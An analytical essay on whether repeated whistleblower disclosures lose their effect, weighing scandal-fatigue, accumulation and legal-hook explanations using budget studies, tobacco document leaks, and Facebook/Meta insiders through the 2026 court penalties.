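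The best evidence for the theory comes from budgets. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, plotted yearly changes in categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. They found far more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would have, with few in between. The changes should roughly follow a bell curve if officials weighed many sources of information and responded in proportion. In a simulation, they got a similar shape to the real budget changes by giving one of five indicators 80 per cent of the weight, as if officials fixed on one sign of trouble and neglected the rest.

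Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* that resistance to change increases at later stages of the policy process in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. This helps to explain why hearings like Zatko's are easier to get than laws.

This does not show that insider disclosures supply the pressure. Baumgartner and Jones accept that one overwhelming event can also set off a sudden change. If a legislature acts after a fourth disclosure, the first three may have made action more likely, or the fourth may have been much stronger. Either explanation would fit a long period of inaction followed by a burst of activity.

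### A threshold that the fourth disclosure crosses

Suppose a first disclosure adds 10 units of pressure on a legislature, and each later one adds 70 per cent as much as the one before. The legislature acts once the total reaches 25.

| Disclosure | Pressure added | Total if nothing fades | Total if a tenth fades between disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
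| 3 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 25.3 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 27.7 | 21.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 29.4 | 20.7 |

If nothing fades, the legislature acts at the fourth disclosure, which adds about a third as much pressure as the first.

But the legislature may never act. After *n* disclosures the total is 10 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) / 0.3, which approaches 33.3 but never reaches it. If the threshold were 35, no number of insiders would be enough. Fading can also prevent action, as the last column shows. If only a tenth of the pressure disappears between disclosures, the total peaks at 21.1 and then falls, even though each insider still adds to it.

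A slower decline would change the result. If the second disclosure added half as much as the first, the third a third as much and so on, and nothing faded, the total would eventually pass any threshold. But reaching 35 would take nineteen disclosures, and few firms have that many insiders willing to come forward. The accumulation view therefore holds only if each disclosure adds something, the additions shrink slowly and the record lasts.

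Jones and Baumgartner use a more elaborate model of this kind, in which signals below the threshold get a partial response and the unanswered part carries over. In their model, contrary signals can also cancel the accumulated pressure, so that the issue goes away without action. Partial responses can work against insiders, because small concessions can postpone a large one. If hearings and voluntary pledges relieve a fifth of the pressure from each disclosure in the table, and the pressure doesn't otherwise fade, the legislature acts at the eighth disclosure instead of the fourth.

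### Tobacco, from the leak to the law

Supporters of the accumulation view often cite the tobacco industry. In 1994, the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies swore before Congress that they did not believe cigarettes were addictive. Less than a month later, according to the encyclopedia entry *Documents*, a box of several thousand confidential pages belonging to one of those companies, Brown & Williamson, arrived at the University of California, San Francisco. A paralegal at a law firm representing the company had copied them.

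UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation Documents* recounts that the sender used the name "Mr. Butts". The recipient, Professor Stanton Glantz, put the papers in the university library, and Brown & Williamson sued unsuccessfully to have them removed. Researchers and lawyers could still read the documents long after the news coverage had ended, so the disclosure could continue to have an effect.

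Other sources soon corroborated the documents. In July 1995, the medical journal *JAMA* published a series of papers on them. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced the series, explains that the researchers combined the anonymous leak with material from Congress and the private papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco. Several former industry employees also gave accounts, including Jeffrey Wigand, who had been a research executive at Brown & Williamson. In November 1995, CBS held back an interview with him because it feared a lawsuit.

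Official action took much longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it the power. The federal government had sued the industry on 22 September 1999, according to Clear The Air. In August 2006, a judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, fifteen years after the leak.

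In *Big Tobacco wars hint at how long Congress could take to crack* (Gordon, 2021), Phil Schiliro, a congressional aide during the tobacco fight, says public opinion "really started to shift" against the industry during those years. The accumulation view predicts such a shift, but it is hard to say how much the insiders contributed. Doctors had warned about smoking for decades, state governments were suing the companies, and control of Congress and the White House had changed by 2009. The Supreme Court's ruling also means part of the delay came from a missing legal power rather than a lack of pressure. Like other famous cases, this one doesn't show how often similar leaks lead nowhere.

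### Telling a delay from a failure

The obvious objection is that this view can explain any outcome. Its defenders can count anything that has followed Haugen's disclosure, such as the verdicts against Meta, as a success. If nothing has followed, they can say that tobacco took fifteen years and ask critics to wait until 2036. Baumgartner and colleagues admit that their theory cannot predict when change will come on a particular issue, so it doesn't help set a deadline for judging the view.

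The view does make other predictions that could fail. Suppose authorities penalise 10 in every 100 firms within five years of a first serious disclosure. If disclosures add up, the figure should be clearly higher for the five years after a fourth disclosure of similar strength. Firms with four disclosures probably also behave worse than firms with one, which would raise the second figure even if disclosures didn't add up. So a second figure of 10 or lower would be strong evidence against the view, while a higher one would be only weak evidence for it.

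Another way to test this view is to read what officials write when they act. If earlier disclosures mattered, complaints, judgments and committee reports should use the earlier insiders' documents or show that somebody opened the case because of them. If officials rely only on the latest insider, the earlier ones probably did little. The tobacco case gives this view only moderate support. The judge relied heavily on internal company records, but lawyers had obtained many of them through litigation rather than from leakers.

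Time limits on lawsuits could also keep disclosures from adding up. Once the deadline for suing over a statement has passed, the firm may go unpunished for it even if a later insider proves it was a lie. Older documents could still help show a pattern, but only if the misconduct continued.

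## The view that content and legal powers matter more than the count

Counting disclosures treats them as interchangeable, which they aren't. One insider may bring an email in which the chief executive approves a lie, and the next may bring a general complaint about the firm's culture. If the second gets less response, fatigue isn't needed to explain it, and even ten such complaints may be weaker evidence than the email. On this view, when a later disclosure gets less response, it is usually because it was weaker, came out in a busy week or went to a body with no power to act on it.

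Some decline is likely even if insiders' material doesn't get worse over time, because people tend to start counting after an unusually big disclosure. Suppose the strength of each disclosure were decided by rolling a die, and reporters began to follow a firm only after a six. The next disclosure would score 3.5 on average, a fall of 42 per cent, even though nobody had lost interest. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Few insiders will have as many documents as Haugen did, so a comparison that starts with her will make most of her successors look like failures.

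### Weaker scandals rather than tired citizens

Political scientists have tested this idea on European elections, which are covered by regular surveys and expert reports. In *Scandal Fatigue*, Kumlin and Esaiasson (2009) checked reports on 153 parliamentary elections in 19 West European countries between 1977 and 2007 for mentions of a scandal. Few reports mentioned one in the late 1970s, but roughly 40 to 50 per cent did in the later years.

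They then looked at how satisfied people were with the way democracy worked in their country, on a scale from 1 to 4, usually in the half-year after the election. In countries with no earlier scandal elections, satisfaction was 0.25 points lower after an election with a scandal than after one without. Each earlier scandal election shrank the gap by about 0.09 points, so it was gone after two or three, which looks like fatigue.

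But the result changed when Kumlin and Esaiasson separated the scandals by how many people they involved. Scandals that implicated politicians from several parties lowered satisfaction by 0.40 points, and this effect did not fade as scandals accumulated. These scandals had not become more common. Most of the increase came from scandals about a single politician, which had done little harm from the start.

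A shift of this kind can produce a large decline in average harm. Suppose that at first 10 in every 100 elections involve a scandal, and five of those scandals implicate several parties. Later, 45 in every 100 involve a scandal, but still only five implicate several parties. If each of those five does 0.40 points of harm and the rest do none, the average harm per scandal election falls from 0.20 points to about 0.04, even though citizens react to each type of scandal as before.

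*Scandal Fatigue?* (2011), the published version of the study, attributes the decline to changes in the scandals rather than in how citizens react to a given type. The earlier working paper's explanation was more mixed, because it found that reactions to one type had changed. Scandals about a single politician had almost no effect on satisfaction at first, but came to have a positive effect as scandals accumulated. Kumlin and Esaiasson suggested that people might be pleased to see the system remove a wrongdoer, or might have come to distrust the journalists and side with the accused. Distrust that grows with each story would be a form of response fatigue, and the published article still considers whether citizens have become more critical of such stories.

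The finding about serious scandals also rests on few cases. Scandals implicated several parties in 22 per cent of scandal elections, or about a dozen. The survey analysis used even fewer, because it covered 14 countries and elections from 1981 to 2001. With a sample that small, Kumlin and Esaiasson could easily have missed a moderate decline.

### Competition from other news

A strong disclosure can still fail if it comes out in a week crowded with other news. In *Scandal Potential*, Nyhan (2014) studied when American presidents suffer scandals, using the *Washington Post* from 1977 to 2008. He found 28 scandals, dating each from the first front-page story in which the *Post*'s reporters called the controversy a scandal in their own voice. He measured how crowded the news was by the length of the first three items on the television networks' evening news, which run longer when something big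 has happened.

Nyhan looked at the extra news created by events unrelated to presidential misconduct, such as hurricanes, plane crashes and celebrity deaths. A simple comparison of busy and quiet weeks would mislead, because a scandal itself makes the news busier. No scandal in his data began in a week with one of these events. He illustrated the size of the effect with a quiet week in March 1992, when the *Post* first recognised a scandal over government-backed loans to Iraq. In his model, the chance of a new scandal that week was 10.5 per cent, but it would have been 3.6 per cent with as much other news as after Princess Diana's death in 1997.

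The direction of this effect is more reliable than its exact size. Nyhan's model subtracts the same amount from the risk of a new scandal in every week. Since new scandals began in fewer than 2 per cent of weeks, a shock that large would produce a negative probability for an average week.

The audience mattered too. Scandals were more likely when the opposition party's supporters disapproved of the president, even after Nyhan accounted for the number of past scandals. In the week when a leak of a CIA officer's name became a scandal for George W. Bush, his approval among Democrats was 16 per cent, and the model put the chance of a scandal at 52 per cent. At 80 per cent approval, where Bush had stood after the September 11 attacks, the chance would have been 11 per cent, even though the leak would have been just as serious.

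One of Nyhan's results fits the pessimists' view better. The risk of a new scandal was low soon after the last one, rose slowly for about two years and then climbed steeply. He describes this as "scandal fever" giving way to "scandal fatigue", after which pressure builds again. Gaps that long were rare, so the steep part of the curve is based on little data. But if he is right, fatigue exists but wears off, so an insider who comes forward soon after another is worse off than one who comes forward years later.

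Competing news can affect what happens to the accused as well as what people read. In *Politicians under Investigation*, Garz and Sörensen studied German politicians who lost their immunity from prosecution. They used competing news to isolate the effect of coverage and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage made resignation 22.3 percentage points more likely.

The same problem affects news about companies, and officials may make it worse. Garz and Maaß (2021), in *Cartels in the European Union, antitrust action, and public attention*, found that unrelated news lowered public attention to the European Commission's cartel cases. They also found that some of the Commission's actions were more likely to coincide with events such as the Olympics when a cartel included more EU firms. Whatever the reason for that timing, a cartel can get little attention because of when officials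 acted, even if the public would have been interested.

News congestion better explains why a particular disclosure fails than why disclosures lose their effect over time. It could cause a steady decline only if later insiders kept coming forward in busier news weeks than earlier ones.

### Fifty years of political scandals

The content view would be weaker if similar misconduct now had milder consequences than it used to. Rottinghaus (2023), in *Do Scandals Matter?*, looked for such a change in scandals involving presidents, governors and members of Congress from 1972 to 2021. He found that politicians generally survived scandals more in the recent, polarised era. In The Fulcrum's *Voters Shrug Off Scandals, Paying a Price in Lost Trust*, he adds that across more than 800 scandals, politicians in recent decades have stayed in office longer and faced fewer consequences.

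According to Washington Monthly's review of the book *Scandal*, the resignation rate was 47 per cent in the Watergate era, about 50 per cent in the 1980s, about 40 per cent under Clinton, 43 per cent under George W. Bush and 45 per cent in Trump's first term. If repetition steadily weakened the response, the rate should not have risen after the Clinton years. Michigan Public's *What does it mean if political scandals matter less?* (2026) reports that resignations continue, with two members of Congress, one from each party, resigning in April 2026 amid allegations about their conduct. But the rates may understate how much the response has weakened. The review argues that Trump's scandals were more serious than Clinton's, and more serious scandals should have led to more resignations if standards had stayed the same.

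Election results show a sharper break. Brian Hamel and Michael Miller compared House members involved in about 100 scandals between 1980 and 2010 with similar members without scandals. As Hamel explains in the Niskanen Center's *Why scandals don't add up to damage candidates* (2023), a scandal reduced a member's vote share by about four percentage points on average, and by eight if the *New York Times* covered it. The researchers detected no loss from scandals without media coverage. After 1994, however, they found no loss of votes from scandals, and members raised more money after a scandal than before it.

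Hamel attributes this to partisanship, arguing that control of the House became closely contested in 1994 and voters grew less willing to help the other side win. Weaker material is a poor explanation, since there is no obvious reason why scandals should have become trivial after that year, and repetition doesn't explain it well either. Some of the wider decline may also come from thinner coverage, because voters can't punish scandals they haven't heard about. Rottinghaus reports that a typical House scandal once produced 70 or more stories in the district's largest newspaper and now produces about 23.

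Mandi Bates Bailey and Steven Nawara studied the count more directly. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, they found that a scandal can hurt a candidate, but several scandals hurt no more than one. Bailey attributes this to a limit on how much voters can take in about a candidate. The finding challenges the accumulation view because it suggests that scandals after the first can have little or no further effect, at least on voters.

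### How far politicians resemble firms

Firms mostly lack the partisans who protect politicians. A Republican who votes against a Republican over a scandal helps the Democrats. Closing a social media account may mean losing touch with friends, but it doesn't help an opposing side. So if partisanship is the main reason politicians now survive scandals, as Rottinghaus thinks, the response to corporate misconduct should have weakened less than the response to political scandals.

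Unlike politicians, firms do not face regular elections that could remove them. Nyhan argues that a presidential scandal needs both the press and an opposition party, which wants to damage the president and keeps supplying reporters with material. Firms have no permanent opposition of this kind. Rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers partly fill this role, but rivals may have the same problem themselves, and lawyers want cases they can win. Legal powers therefore probably matter more for firms than for politicians, and public anger probably matters less.

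The measures differ as well, because satisfaction with democracy concerns a whole system. Its closest equivalent would be trust in the technology industry, not blame for one firm. Kumlin and Esaiasson excluded bad policy, and Rottinghaus excluded incompetence and policy failures. These exclusions matter a great deal for insiders, because a worker who reveals a lawful but dangerous practice is closer to the excluded cases than to a bribery scandal. Neither data set can show how people respond to such a disclosure.

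### The legal hook

A legal hook is a law that the disclosed conduct may break and that some body has the power to enforce. Suppose an engineer leaks a memo telling managers that strangers can watch customers through the firm's home security cameras. What happens next depends largely on facts outside the memo:

- If the firm is listed on a stock exchange and told investors that it knew of no serious flaws, the memo is evidence of securities fraud, and the SEC can investigate.
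- If it advertised the cameras as private, the FTC can treat the advertising as deceptive.
- If a safety law sets minimum security standards for such devices, a regulator can order a recall or a fine without proving that anyone lied.
- If none of these laws applies, an official may believe every word of the memo and be unable to do anything except express concern.

The evidence is identical in all four cases. More copies of the memo would not help in the last case, but a single old sales brochure might, because it could show that the firm broke a promise by taking an otherwise lawful risk. Many warnings about AI describe lawful risks of this kind.

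As the FDA found with tobacco, officials can do little without legal authority, but someone must also be willing to use it. Washington Monthly's review notes that scandals involving governors have fallen markedly since 2011, and attributes the lower count to weaker oversight rather than better behaviour. In 38 states, one party now controls both the governorship and the legislature, and legislators have little reason to investigate a governor of their own party.

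A legal basis for action does not guarantee a result, as the dismissal of the investors' suit against Twitter showed. It gives officials a reason to investigate and the power to demand documents, but they may still lose, settle for a small sum or decide to put their staff on another case.

The strongest reply to this argument is that earlier disclosures can lead to new legal powers. If they persuaded a legislature to pass a safety law, the next insider can rely on that law only because of people who seemed to have failed. Repetition also sometimes matters under existing law. The European Commission can raise a cartel fine for repeated violations, although the total can't exceed 10 per cent of a company's annual turnover. But that increase depends on the number of violations, so four workers who reveal the same cartel don't make it a repeated violation.

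Some argue that a disclosure's effect depends on whether an agency has the legal power to act on it. This argument is mostly deduced from what agencies can and cannot do, and it is more convincing about penalties than about other effects, such as public anger. Newspaper readers can get angry without knowing whether a law was broken. A lawful practice can therefore cause an enormous scandal, and the public may take no interest in a clear breach of accounting rules that concerns the SEC.

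### A fifth disclosure about one firm

When five insiders have come forward about the same firm, the three views differ most clearly on what happens if the fifth disclosure is as strong as the first, or if only one of the five reveals a breach of the law.

| The fifth disclosure | If repetition wears the response out | If disclosures add up | If content and legal powers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
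| As strong as the first, with a similar legal hook and as much competing news | Less response than the first got | Perhaps less news coverage, but a better chance of official action | About the same response as the first got |
| Proves a lie to investors, after four disclosures of lawful risks | Less response than if it had come first | More than if it had come first, because the earlier warnings help to prove what managers knew | About what it would have got if it had come first |
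| Reveals a lawful risk, after four disclosures of illegal conduct | Little response of any kind | Possibly the push that makes a legislature act | No penalty for the new conduct, though the earlier cases may continue |

The disagreement is about whether order matters. If content decides everything, an insider with proof of a lie will have the same effect whether they come forward first or fifth. Pessimists would want that insider to go first, before people lose interest, while those who think disclosures build on each other would want the insider to go last, when the record is longest.

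Each view could be right about a different response. Fatigue is most plausible for attention and anger, where the moral repetition effect also appears, though that effect is small. The content view is most plausible for legal consequences, because a court needs proof of particular facts regardless of how the judge feels about the firm. Legislative action falls between the two. Legislatures can address a lawful risk by changing the law, so a long record of disclosures may help them even when no agency has a case.

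To test the content view, researchers would need to rate the strength of each disclosure and the legal grounds it gives for action before they know what followed. Otherwise, they could too easily attribute every failure to weak evidence. They could then compare the fifth disclosure about one firm with an equally rated first disclosure about another that came out in a similarly busy week. If the fifth still got less response, content and timing would not explain the difference well, and the pessimists would have a much stronger case than they do now.

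## Did the response to Facebook and Meta insiders fade?

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has had a longer run of insider disclosures than any other technology firm. If repeated disclosures weaken the response, the decline should be visible here. A decline is hard to find in hearings, which followed disclosures about as quickly in 2025 as in 2018, or in penalties, which were by far the largest in 2026. News coverage may have declined, but nobody appears to have counted articles or searches consistently across the whole series, so the belief that people have stopped listening to Meta insiders rests mostly on impressions.

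### A story that got bigger the second time

The first of these disclosures came from Christopher Wylie, who had worked for Cambridge Analytica rather than Facebook. In March 2018, the *Observer* and the *New York Times* published his account of how the consultancy had obtained data that a personality quiz collected from Facebook profiles. He supported his account with emails, contracts and invoices. ABC News' *Facebook trial over Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal begins in New Mexico* (2026) puts the number of profiles at roughly 87 million.

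The *Guardian* reported the core of the Cambridge Analytica story in December 2015, when the consultancy was working for Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, but the report drew very little response. Within a month of the 2018 reports, Facebook's shares had fallen sharply and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was answering questions from more than 40 senators. By then Donald Trump, another of the consultancy's clients, was president, and a man who had helped to build the scheme was describing it on camera. These changes easily outweighed any weakening effect of repetition.

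California's consumer privacy law of June 2018 mentions Cambridge Analytica in its opening findings, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, the largest penalty against the company until 2026.

### Zhang and Haugen

Sophie Zhang's job at Facebook was to find fake accounts and fake likes. She discovered politicians and governments using them to mislead their own citizens in countries including Honduras and Azerbaijan, and thought the company was far too slow to stop it. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, counts more than 25 countries in her findings. Facebook fired her in 2020. On her last day she posted a long memo to her colleagues, which *BuzzFeed News* obtained and reported on that September. She told her story under her own name in the *Guardian* in April 2021, but no congressional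 hearing followed.

Frances Haugen's documents began to appear five months later. If people were already tiring of Facebook insiders, she should have done worse than Zhang, and she did far better. The two disclosures differ in almost every respect:

| | Zhang | Haugen |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Political manipulation, mostly outside the United States | Harm to teenagers, special treatment for celebrities, hate speech, trafficking and more |
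| Documents | Her own memo and records connected with her work | Tens of thousands of pages from many teams |
| Press plan | None at first, because a memo for colleagues leaked | Months of preparation with one newspaper, followed by television and then many other newspapers |
| Legal and press help | No comparable team | Whistleblower Aid and professional publicists |
| Personal reception | Sympathetic but limited coverage, and an invitation to testify in Britain | Praise from senators of both parties, and invitations from several legislatures |

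Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. The subject probably mattered most. American senators represent many parents of teenagers and very few Hondurans, and fake accounts in a foreign election break few laws that an American agency can enforce. Haugen's preparation must have helped too. Zhang had turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 so that she could criticise the company, but then lost control of when her story came out. Haugen also seemed at ease on television, while Zhang seemed uncomfortable with publicity.

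Haugen spread her material over roughly two months:

1. Whistleblower Aid filed complaints with the SEC on her behalf, and Congress received redacted copies of the documents.
2. From 13 September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a series based on the documents without naming her.
3. On 3 October she revealed her identity on the television programme *60 Minutes*. Two days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee.
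4. In late October, a group of 17 American news organisations published their own stories from the redacted copies.
5. By early November she had also testified to the British and European parliaments.

Each step gave reporters something new to write about, even though the evidence stayed the same. Releasing the material in steps is a good way around editors' dislike of old news, but it also makes Haugen a hard standard for later insiders to meet, because people remember her series of disclosures as one. The approach may have reached its limit in late October, when dozens of articles came out within days and competed with one another. Few of them are as well remembered as the *Journal*'s report that the company knew Instagram could harm teenage girls' mental health and body image.

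### From Béjar to the researchers of 2025

Arturo Béjar ran a team responsible for protecting Facebook's users from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant on well-being at Instagram from 2019 to 2021, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. He brought the results of an internal survey in which, according to the Tech Oversight Project, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. He also had an email he had sent to Zuckerberg and other executives on the day Haugen testified, warning them about the problem.

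The *Journal* published his account in November 2023, and he testified before a Senate subcommittee five days later. Much of what he said resembled Haugen's claims about teenagers, but he added a figure for how often the harm occurred and a dated warning that could help prove what executives knew.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. It accused the company of developing censorship tools for the Chinese government in the hope of operating in China. Meta dismissed the book as a mix of outdated, previously reported claims and false accusations about its executives. Calling a claim "previously reported" is an attempt to benefit from response fatigue, whether or not any exists. Meta then persuaded an arbitrator to stop her from promoting the book, but it still became a bestseller. She testified to a Senate subcommittee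 in April.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Meta that month about its reported efforts to silence Wynn-Williams. Fifteen months later, in another letter, Grassley (2026) complained that Meta had still not fully answered his questions. By then she had sued the company, alleging among other things that it had sent someone to watch her at a literary festival in Wales.

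In May 2025, six current and former employees gave Congress a large set of documents about Meta's virtual reality products and its other platforms. Four stayed anonymous, and the other two, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified on 9 September, the day after the *Washington Post* published the story. The group's lawyers wrote that dozens of other outlets around the world also covered it. This claim, from the insiders' own side, is the closest thing to a count of the disclosure's coverage.

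Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, sued Meta on the day the *Post*'s story appeared. He alleged that thousands of employees could access sensitive user data and that the company had rejected fixes to stop hackers from taking over accounts. If either disclosure got less coverage than Haugen's, part of the reason may be that both came out on the same day.

### Whether Meta restricted its own research

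Sattizahn and Savage told senators that Haugen's disclosure had changed how Meta did research. According to the Tech Oversight Project's account of the group's claims, lawyers told researchers to run sensitive studies under attorney–client privilege, which usually keeps communications with lawyers out of court. Researchers were supposed to avoid words such as "illegal", reword surveys so that children would not mention harm, and stop collecting data that showed young children using the products. The group's lawyers cite a 2023 exchange in which a Meta lawyer advised a researcher against collecting such data "due to regulatory concerns".

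Meta called this a false narrative based on a few selected documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That figure answers a claim that research had stopped, but it does little to address the insiders' main complaint, which was about what researchers could ask and write down.

Evidence from the New Mexico case suggests that Meta did not restrict all of its research on teenagers. The state's First Judicial District Court quotes an internal presentation from August 2022, nearly a year after Haugen testified, which reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. Another, from June 2023, reported that younger users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives. So the restrictions may have applied mainly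 to virtual reality, or Meta may have enforced them unevenly.

If the insiders are even partly right, later disclosures could get a weaker response because the firm writes less down. To outsiders this would look like fatigue, although the audience would be as interested as ever. Writing less down could also hurt the firm, since somebody could leak a written instruction not to record something.

Meta has also tried to discourage leaks. Early in 2025 its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that people expect leaks to put pressure on the company to change, but "the opposite is more likely". In a letter that Grassley attached to his own, the insiders' lawyers allege that Meta dismissed two of the four anonymous researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, because they had cooperated with Congress. As far as the lawyers know, each was the only person on his team to lose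 his job at the time. Meta said the reason was a reorganisation. These are one side's allegations, but the dismissals could discourage future insiders even if Meta's reason was genuine.

### Quick hearings and slow legislation

Hearings are the only official response that occurred often enough to compare across the series. The table shows how long after the main news report each insider's story reached a legislature.

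| Insider | Main news report or publication | Hearing | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wylie | 17 March 2018 | Zuckerberg before two full Senate committees, 10 April 2018 | 24 |
| Zhang | 12 April 2021 | British parliamentary committee, 18 October 2021 | 189 |
| Haugen | 13 September 2021 | Senate subcommittee, 5 October 2021 | 22 |
| Béjar | 2 November 2023 | Senate subcommittee, 7 November 2023 | 5 |
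| Wynn-Williams | 11 March 2025 | Senate subcommittee, 9 April 2025 | 29 |
| Sattizahn and Savage | 8 September 2025 | Senate subcommittee, 9 September 2025 | 1 |

Apart from Zhang, nobody waited longer than a month for a hearing, and the most recent insiders waited one day. However, those researchers had given Congress their documents almost four months earlier, and the *Post* published just before a hearing the subcommittee had already planned. Legislators and insiders have become better at coordinating, so a shorter gap between publication and hearing does not necessarily show greater interest.

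The hearings also got smaller. In 2018 two full committees questioned the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, while every Senate hearing with a later insider took place before a subcommittee. Zuckerberg returned in January 2024, three months after Béjar came forward, and apologised to parents whose children had been harmed online. But in 2026 the Judiciary Committee postponed a June hearing on social media companies to late July, and the researchers' lawyers wrote that Zuckerberg had made it "crystal clear" he did not want to testify. Senators' willingness to hold hearings seems to have lasted better than their ability to get the chief executive to testify.

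The best-known federal bill to follow Haugen's disclosures was the Kids Online Safety Act, which senators introduced in February 2022. It would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, which suggests that senators had not lost interest. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, and its sponsors introduced it again in 2025. Its opponents included civil liberties groups worried about censorship and technology companies worried about the cost, and their objections did not depend on how many disclosures there had been. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge wrote that industry-wide rules on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll still needed action by legislators or the executive.

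### The penalties of 2026

The courts acted much later than Congress but did far more. On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled people in New Mexico about children's safety on its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. In August, the judge ruled that the platforms were also contributing to a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. Meta said it would appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

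A day after the Santa Fe verdict, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. Meta's share is 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, which is trivial for a company of its size. But according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), no jury had previously treated social media apps as defective products, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Both companies said they would appeal.

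In August, Meta settled with 48 states that had accused it of designing features to addict children. The settlement, which needs a court's approval, could cost Meta up to $18 billion over ten years, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*. The states had already begun a trial in Oakland, California. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement, and individuals and school districts can still sue.

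New Mexico then won a separate case about privacy and content moderation. On 25 September, another Santa Fe jury found 26 of 29 public statements by the company and its executives to be wilfully deceptive. Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, explains how the jury counted violations. For each of 11 statements in major news outlets it counted 2.1 million, roughly the population of the state. For each of 15 statements through the company's own channels, it counted 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020:

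11 × 2,100,000 + 15 × 1,386,648 = 43,899,720 violations

At $5,000 per violation, the maximum penalty was about $219.5 billion. On 21 October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $569 per violation. MPR News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) calls it the largest fine against the company. It is five times what the FTC imposed in 2019 for much of the same conduct.

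New Mexico's lawyers had argued that only a sum large enough to move the share price would change Meta's behaviour. After the announcement, the shares were trading 2 per cent higher. Meta was due to report its quarterly earnings that afternoon, so the rise may have been unrelated to the case, but investors evidently did not expect the company to pay $25 billion soon.

### How much the cases owed to insiders

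If these penalties were the delayed result of insider disclosures, they strongly support the accumulation view. The connection is clearest for the largest group of states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, writes that their investigation followed newspaper reports based on Haugen's documents, first by the *Journal* in 2021. Ruwitch (2026), in *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, reports that Béjar led the testimony in Oakland and told jurors that the company put profit before safety in designing its products. Meta settled a week later. Haugen apparently helped to start the case, and Béjar helped to present it nearly five years later.

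New Mexico's child-safety case depended less on insiders. State investigators posed as children on accounts they created and recorded the sexual approaches they received. In *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, Lee (2026) reports that jurors also saw Meta's internal correspondence and heard from executives, experts, teachers and former employees turned whistleblowers. SiliconANGLE (2026) names Béjar among those former employees. Sattizahn also testified, and Meta's lawyers asked him during cross-examination to confirm the identities of two of his anonymous colleagues.

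The judge's later ruling better indicates what he found useful. Of its 79 findings of fact, only two cite Béjar. One quotes his remark that a product good at connecting people with their interests will also connect a man interested in little girls with little girls. The next finding supports this with a 2019 internal document reporting that 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. Most of the other findings rely on internal presentations, government data and experts. This fits the content view, because an internal number is harder to dispute than a former employee's opinion. But the ruling covers the nuisance claim, so it can't show what persuaded the jury that imposed the $375 million.

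In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyers relied heavily on internal documents about attracting children and on their questioning of Zuckerberg. Lawyers normally get such documents through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant material. Earlier disclosures may still have helped, since a lawyer who knows that a survey exists can ask for it, but we can't tell from a document's exhibit number whether that happened.

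| Case | Amount | Role of insiders | Other main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million | Béjar, Sattizahn and others testified | Undercover accounts, internal documents, experts |
| Los Angeles, one user | $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million | No clear role for the well-known insiders | Internal documents, executives' testimony |
| 48 states, child safety | Up to $18 billion | Haugen's documents preceded the investigation, and Béjar testified | Executives' testimony, though the trial ended early |
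| New Mexico, privacy and moderation | $25 billion | Wylie's disclosure exposed the scandal, and a former employee testified | Public statements, video depositions |

The $25 billion case shows an effect of disclosure that the three views mostly leave out. Hendricks (2026) reports in *Potential $219 billion penalty* that more than 18.1 million of the violations, about two-fifths, concerned what Facebook said in response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Wylie's disclosure had led the company to promise to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who misused data and notify everybody affected, and the jury found that statements about these promises were deceptive. An insider can therefore create grounds for legal action without revealing any crime, if the firm responds by falsely reassuring the public.

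Other people had to show that the reassurances were empty. A former Facebook employee told jurors that pressure to finish and executives' anger about the cost had weakened the investigation of app developers, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. Jurors also heard of criticism from Gibson Dunn, a law firm that worked on the investigation, and from Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's second-in-command. A Meta vice president replied that these critics had not understood how the company handled data, according to Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told*.

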